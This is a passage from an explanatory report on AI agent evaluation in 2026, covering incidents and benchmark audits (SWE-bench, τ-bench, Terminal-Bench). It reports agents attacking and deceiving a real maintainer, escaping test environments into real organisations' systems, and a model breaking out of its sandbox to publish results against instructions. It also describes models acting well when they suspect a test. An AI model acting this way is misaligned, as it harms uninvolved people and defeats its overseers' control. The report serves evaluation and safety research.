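| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

Astra's rate is the hardest to interpret, because Astra nearly always said at some point that its tools' output was fake, and recognising a simulation could make a model look worse than it is. Mythos 5, which attacked most often, rarely said that its tools' output was fake. Newer Anthropic models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. They may have behaved well because of that suspicion, so their low rates could make them look better than they are. The 8% rate for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because about three quarters of its runs filled the model's available memory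 before the planned end.

In the July incident, Mythos 5 described the real maintainer as simulated. This is a strong argument against discounting an attack because the agent says its target is simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had better information. They took the record of the run up to just before the agent submitted its malicious code and edited the agent's summary of its earlier work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the agent continue with simulated tools.

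Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 samples. When asked directly, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Other models showed the same gap between their answers and their actions, though its size depended on the wording of the question.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect the cause is "motivated reasoning", meaning the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect and that the tools in these experiments were simulated. Still, the results give evaluators good reason to take an attack seriously even when the agent has said that nobody involved is real.

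### What evaluators had assumed

AISI's incident was one of several in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed cases in which agents under evaluation reached the systems of real organisations. These disclosures show that some common assumptions about testing were wrong.

Some evaluations wrongly assumed that their test environments were closed. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's models gained access to three organisations after a configuration error left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet, as Help Net Security reports.

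AISI, by contrast, knew that its agents could reach the internet but expected them to use it only for the exercise. It had judged the risk of this access acceptable for earlier models, and says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

Evaluators also expected agents to infer the limits of their task. According to OpenAI, AISI's instructions listed the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they weren't, and AISI intended everything outside the simulated range to be off limits. But AISI hadn't specifically told the agents not to deceive people or misuse internet access. AISI says it had previously been unclear whether models with alignment training needed such instructions.

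AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default, and it is adding finer controls on what agents can reach. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an action during a run, because its general security monitoring detected the July activity only afterwards. Before a test, staff will check that an agent can solve the task by the intended route. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said it would review its procedures for outside testers after AISI and Irregular, a private testing company, had both reported incidents with its models.

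### Realism and consent

The best argument for live access is that simulations contain only what their designers thought of. AISI did not anticipate how far its agents would go in July, and wrote the simulated scenarios only after seeing what they had done. A simulated internet built a month earlier might not have included maintainers for the agents to deceive. Turning off the internet also removes tools that a real attacker would have, so evaluators may underestimate what a model can do.

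The people whom the agents targeted in July had not agreed to take part. In a pilot, an organisation can tell participants about the agent and set rules for stopping. Evaluators can learn from the July accidents, but it would be hard to defend repeating those runs to get a more precise rate when a simulation can vary the same conditions without involving strangers.

Some live tests avoid this problem because the system's owner consents. In July 2025, CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, a released OpenAI product that could use websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities. The testers first thought the product's defences made both flaws useless to an attacker, but then combined them with an agent hijacking attack that succeeded about half the time. A test of the model alone would have missed these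 flaws, because they were in the software around it.

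## Do the findings improve the next benchmark?

After its agents took unsanctioned actions on the real internet in July 2026, AISI built a simulation of similar situations and ran eight models in it. Other evaluators would like to do this routinely, so that each real-world failure makes the next benchmark better at predicting how agents behave in deployment. Their success depends on how carefully they turn failures into tests, and on whether the developers of widely used benchmarks act on what others find.

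### From a failure to a test

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures of a model that can work on its own for very long periods, which OpenAI had released only to some of its own staff. In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit a pull request on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked outside access, but this one spent an hour looking for a vulnerability, found one, and published the results.

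OpenAI built new tests from incidents like this one but doesn't describe them individually. An evaluator could build one in seven steps:

1. Record the failure. The evaluator saves the full log, both sets of instructions, the sandbox's configuration and the model version, and notes how someone noticed the pull request.
2. Find the cause. The model may have forgotten the instruction about Slack, or decided that the contest's rules took priority. The evaluator restarts the run shortly before the submission and changes one thing at a time. If a reminder about Slack keeps the model off GitHub, it had probably forgotten.
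3. Reduce the failure to a repeatable case. The evaluator swaps GitHub for an imitation, plants a weakness in a closed sandbox, and replaces the contest with a shorter task. The original model should still fail. If it doesn't, the failure probably depended on something that the evaluator removed, such as the length of the run.
4. Write a grader. A run passes if the results reach Slack and nothing reaches the imitation GitHub. Without the first condition, an agent that did nothing would pass.
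5. Vary the case. In some versions, the conflicting instruction arrives by email or the forbidden destination is a shared folder. In others, the user allows GitHub, so a model that has merely learned never to open pull requests will fail.
6. Hold some variants back. It is better to hold back a whole kind, such as every version with an email, because a random selection would leave near copies in the public set.
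7. Rerun older models, to find out whether the failure is new or had simply gone unnoticed.

Older models would probably pass the test because they couldn't find a way out of the sandbox, not because they respected the instruction, so the grader should also record failed attempts to get out.

One clean run after a fix is also weak evidence that the fix worked. OpenAI notes that a replayed run doesn't always repeat the original misbehaviour, partly because of randomness. If the unfixed model fails in 20% of reruns, an evaluator needs 14 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

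OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. OpenAI then restored limited access. It says improving the model's results on the incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This is the most direct claim that learning from failures works, but OpenAI gives no figures to support it and changed several things at once.

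OpenAI also replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But the designers of the safeguards already knew about these situations, so the result is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would catch failures that nobody has seen yet. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi welcomes the pause and the new safeguards but argues that they treat practical incidents and not their cause, a model that will get round its restrictions to finish a task. Held-back variants are a partial answer, because a model that has learned only to avoid GitHub should fail them.

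### The audits of SWE-bench

OpenAI has changed its mind about SWE-bench three times since 2024, each time after engineers checked the tasks. The original 2023 benchmark takes real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), some of the benchmark's tests rejected correct fixes and some bug descriptions were too vague. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

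By February 2026, progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In one problem, the tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In other problems, the tests check for features that aren't in the description.

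There are about 82 of those flawed problems, 16.4% of the full set. If no agent could solve them honestly, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had already scored 81%. The slowdown may therefore be due more to the benchmark than to the models. However, OpenAI audited only problems that a model had struggled with, so it was far more likely to find tests that were too strict than too lenient.

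OpenAI also found that all three models it checked, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. This makes the strict tests more damaging, because a model that has memorized a project's release notes can supply a name that the task description omits. The faulty tasks therefore reward memorization over skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning included the software version that had introduced the required parameter.

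OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* now carries the label "Flawed".

Leading models' scores on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI then audited Pro too, and published the results in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents examined these in depth, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

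If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so the top-scoring model, which passes 80.3%, must pass broken tasks that make up at least 10.3% of the benchmark. Some of these tasks have tests that accept incomplete work. On others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or already known it.

Pro improved on Verified in one respect: OpenAI found fewer and milder signs that models had seen its tasks. But it again had overly strict tests and vague task descriptions. Both benchmarks take their tasks from changes that programmers made for their colleagues, often after long discussions, and the tests that come with such a change tend to check for that solution rather than accept every valid one. Removing bad tasks from one benchmark doesn't prevent the same faults in the next one made the same way. OpenAI now hopes that experienced developers will write benchmark tasks specifically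 to test models. It adds that agents have made audits much easier, so benchmark authors could look for these faults before publishing.

### The successors to τ-bench

Sierra, the company behind Yao and colleagues' τ-bench, has added new kinds of work to its benchmark as well as repairing old tasks.

| Version | Addition | Criticism it answers |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (June 2025) | A telecom company whose customers also use tools | The agent did all the work itself |
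| τ³-bench (March 2026) | A bank with 698 internal documents | The agent received all the rules at the start |
| τ³-bench | Voice calls with accents, noise and interruptions | Customers only typed |
| τ³-bench | Corrections to the older tasks | Expected answers were wrong or ambiguous |

To handle a disputed payment at the bank, the agent may have to find the right policy among the documents, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the bank's tasks, and 40% when it was given exactly the documents it needed. Finding information was therefore a difficulty that the older tasks had left out, but most failures had other causes.

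Testing by voice also exposed failures that typed conversations had hidden. Text models without extended reasoning completed about 54% of the tasks. Voice agents completed 31% to 51% in ideal conditions and 26% to 38% with realistic noise and interruptions. They often misheard a name or an email address and then couldn't confirm who was calling. Sierra's *τ-Voice* reports that the best voice agent had improved to 67% by April 2026. The caller is still simulated, though, and the designers set its patience, so testing by voice doesn't answer the criticism that simulated customers behave unlike real ones.

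The corrections to *τ²-bench* came from an audit by Amazon and from other users of the benchmark, including Anthropic. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a case that shows why they were needed. A customer asked what their other flights cost, and the agent correctly added $402 and $306, but the grader failed it because the answer didn't contain the number 1628.

Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, checked the corrections and found that Sierra had changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks but not the airline's policy. The policy bars passengers with basic economy tickets from changing flights, but lets anyone upgrade their cabin. It doesn't say whether a passenger may upgrade first and then change the flight. The expected answer is yes in one corrected task and no in another. Extra instructions to the simulated customer settle each case separately, so whoever writes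 the next task will face the same gap. Cao argues that one clarifying sentence in the policy would have settled all of these cases.

Such gaps can also distort comparisons between models. Cao found seven airline tasks in the second version that an agent could reasonably handle in more than one way. Excluding them raised GPT-5's success rate from 60.0% to 64.5% but raised two other models' rates by less than a percentage point. Real policies have gaps too, and employees can ask a supervisor when they find one. To predict performance in deployment, a benchmark could keep some ambiguity and give credit to agents that ask.

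### Whether coverage has grown

A benchmark's tasks can improve without covering more of the work people do. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks, to the US government's database of occupations. A language model matched a sample of the tasks to occupations and skills, and human annotators agreed with it about 90% of the time on a smaller sample.

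Together, the 43 benchmarks covered 56.5% of Wang and colleagues' domain taxonomy. The highest coverage by a single benchmark was 47.8%, reached by both GAIA and GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. These figures seem to be shares of job families, because the taxonomy has 23 families and every domain figure in the study is a multiple of 1/23. That would be 13 families for all the benchmarks together and 11 for each of the top two. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary of the study, instead describes the figures as shares of work activities. A family counts as covered if it has a single task, so the share of work activities that benchmarks test could be much lower than 56.5%.

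Coverage of skills looks better, at 35 of 41 (85.4%), but the tasks are very unevenly spread. Most involve computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management gets 1.4% of the tasks and legal work 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. Wang and colleagues think benchmark authors favour work that is easy to specify and check. However, some of the missing families consist mainly of physical work that a software agent couldn't do.

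The study describes one moment, so it can't show a trend directly, but it includes successive versions of some benchmarks. SWE-bench covers three job families and SWE-Bench Pro covers four. τ-bench isn't among the study's 43 benchmarks, and its later versions add industries more than occupations, since the agent still works in customer service. The new benchmarks that start from professional work have widened the range more. Two of them, *APEX-Agents* and *Agents' Last Exam*, came out in 2026 and aren't in the study, so coverage has probably grown since the study, at least for work whose results a grader can check.

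### Judging benchmarks by what they predict

Even a benchmark with broad coverage may poorly predict how agents perform on other tasks. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) propose that leaderboards stop ranking agents by average score alone and give weight to predictive validity. They define this as the correlation between agents' ranks on the benchmark and their ranks on tasks outside it. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

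They work on agents for industrial maintenance and suggest three ways to choose the outside tasks, from the mildest change to the most severe:

- Hold back a random part of the benchmark. Good agreement here is weak evidence, because the tasks are so alike, but poor agreement is a serious warning.
- Rank the agents on every type of task but one, then test them on the remaining type. A ranking based on chillers, for example, should also hold for hydraulic pumps.
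- Reword the tasks without changing what they ask for, by renaming a machine, rephrasing a date or adding irrelevant details.

They then combine an agent's average score with how steady its results are:

$$PV(c)=\alpha\,\bar Y_c-\beta\,\sigma_c-\gamma\,\mathrm{IQR}_c.$$

Here $\bar Y_c$ is the average score of agent $c$, $\sigma_c$ is how much its rank varies across the three tests, and $\mathrm{IQR}_c$ is the spread of its scores between tasks. Patel and colleagues haven't fixed the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The last term could mislead a deployer because it penalises an agent that always fails on the same tasks, and such an agent may be more useful than an erratic one.

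Patel and colleagues report no new experiments, but they say they would give up their position if, for example, rankings inside and outside the benchmark usually had a correlation of 0.85 or more, or if the top three agents almost never fell out of the top five on new tasks.

Patel and colleagues' main evidence is a 149-team competition on their own benchmark. On the track for executing tasks, public and hidden rankings had a correlation of −0.13, but this figure comes from only 13 teams, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.45. The two rankings could therefore be unrelated or moderately similar. The researchers call the result "suggestive only", though even the top of the interval is well below 0.85.

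On the planning track, which had 20 teams, the correlation was 0.69, though *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports 0.62 in an appendix. Either way, the public ranking was informative, but average scores fell by 11.3 points on the hidden tasks. The planning teams also had only eight different public scores, and so many ties make any ranking less reliable.

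Rankings held up better in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026). Its held-back tasks ranked 24 entries in nearly the same order as its public tasks did, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.88. Scores on the two sets differed by 2.7 points on average. Competitors tuning their entries to a public leaderboard may explain part of the difference between this result and the earlier one. But the two results also come from different kinds of task, so comparing them can't show how much tuning matters.

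None of these comparisons is a test against deployment. A hidden test set usually has the same authors, sandbox and kind of grader as the public one, so it is another sample from the benchmark $B$, not from the workplace $W$. Kapoor and colleagues add that held-back tasks may closely resemble the ones developers trained on. Showing predictive validity in the psychologists' sense would require results from actual work. A benchmark could pass the proposal's tests and still predict performance in deployment badly, though one that fails them is unlikely to predict it well.

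### Obstacles and replies

Benchmark authors hesitate to correct tasks because corrections make new scores incomparable with old ones. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 within months of its release, even though people and models had reviewed the tasks beforehand. The instructions and tests did not match in more than half of the 28, and something outside the benchmark, such as a software package, had changed in 43%. Their system looks for such faults by combining users' reports and agents' logs with checks based on the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, and by rerunning the known solution. The maintainers make the final decision.

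They then ran 19 agents on the old and corrected versions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.958, and no agent moved by more than three places. The scores changed more: an agent with 60% on the old version would typically get about 64.5% on the new one. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained over seven points more than that pattern predicts, while the two weakest agents' scores fell. Old results can therefore remain useful after a correction if the authors publish both scores for enough agents.

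Evaluators can save money by rerunning agents on only some of a benchmark's tasks. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, ran one agent on 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen to cover different types of task. This cut the cost from $225 to $47 and gave a success rate within 0.8 points of the full result. However, no way of choosing tasks worked best on every benchmark, and a small sample could easily leave out the few corrected tasks, all of which are worth rerunning.

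Privacy is harder to deal with, because the most useful failures often involve customers' records. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) uses real workplace sessions and masks names, customer numbers and sums of money in its published examples. This protects people but can remove the detail that made a task difficult. Nobody can tell whether an agent respected a $50 limit on refunds if the amounts are missing. Replacing the real values with consistent invented ones would preserve more of the task. A company can also keep its cases private and run each new model on them itself, but then outsiders can't check its graders.

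Publishing a case creates another problem, because developers may train on it and agents may find it online. In OpenAI's speedrun incident, the company soon closed the pull request, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cited it. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, which found and used the idea while another company was testing the model on the same contest. A leak from one company's evaluation had therefore changed the result of another's without any retraining. Held-back variants help until developers have tested so many agent versions against them that they begin to select for the hidden tasks too.

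Finally, incident reports contain only the failures that people notice. Suppose a company's agent deletes the wrong file 100 times a year and puts a wrong figure in a report 900 times. If employees notice 90% of the deletions and 5% of the wrong figures, the incident log will contain 90 deletions and 45 wrong figures. A benchmark built from the log would devote two thirds of its tasks to deletions, which make up a tenth of the failures.

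The company can correct for this by auditing a random sample of runs, including those that nobody complained about. If the audit shows that employees notice only one wrong figure in 20, each logged error should count 20 times. OpenAI's automated audit similarly found calculator hacking without waiting for user reports. But a random sample will usually miss the rarest failures, so tests for those must still come largely from incident reports and red-teaming.
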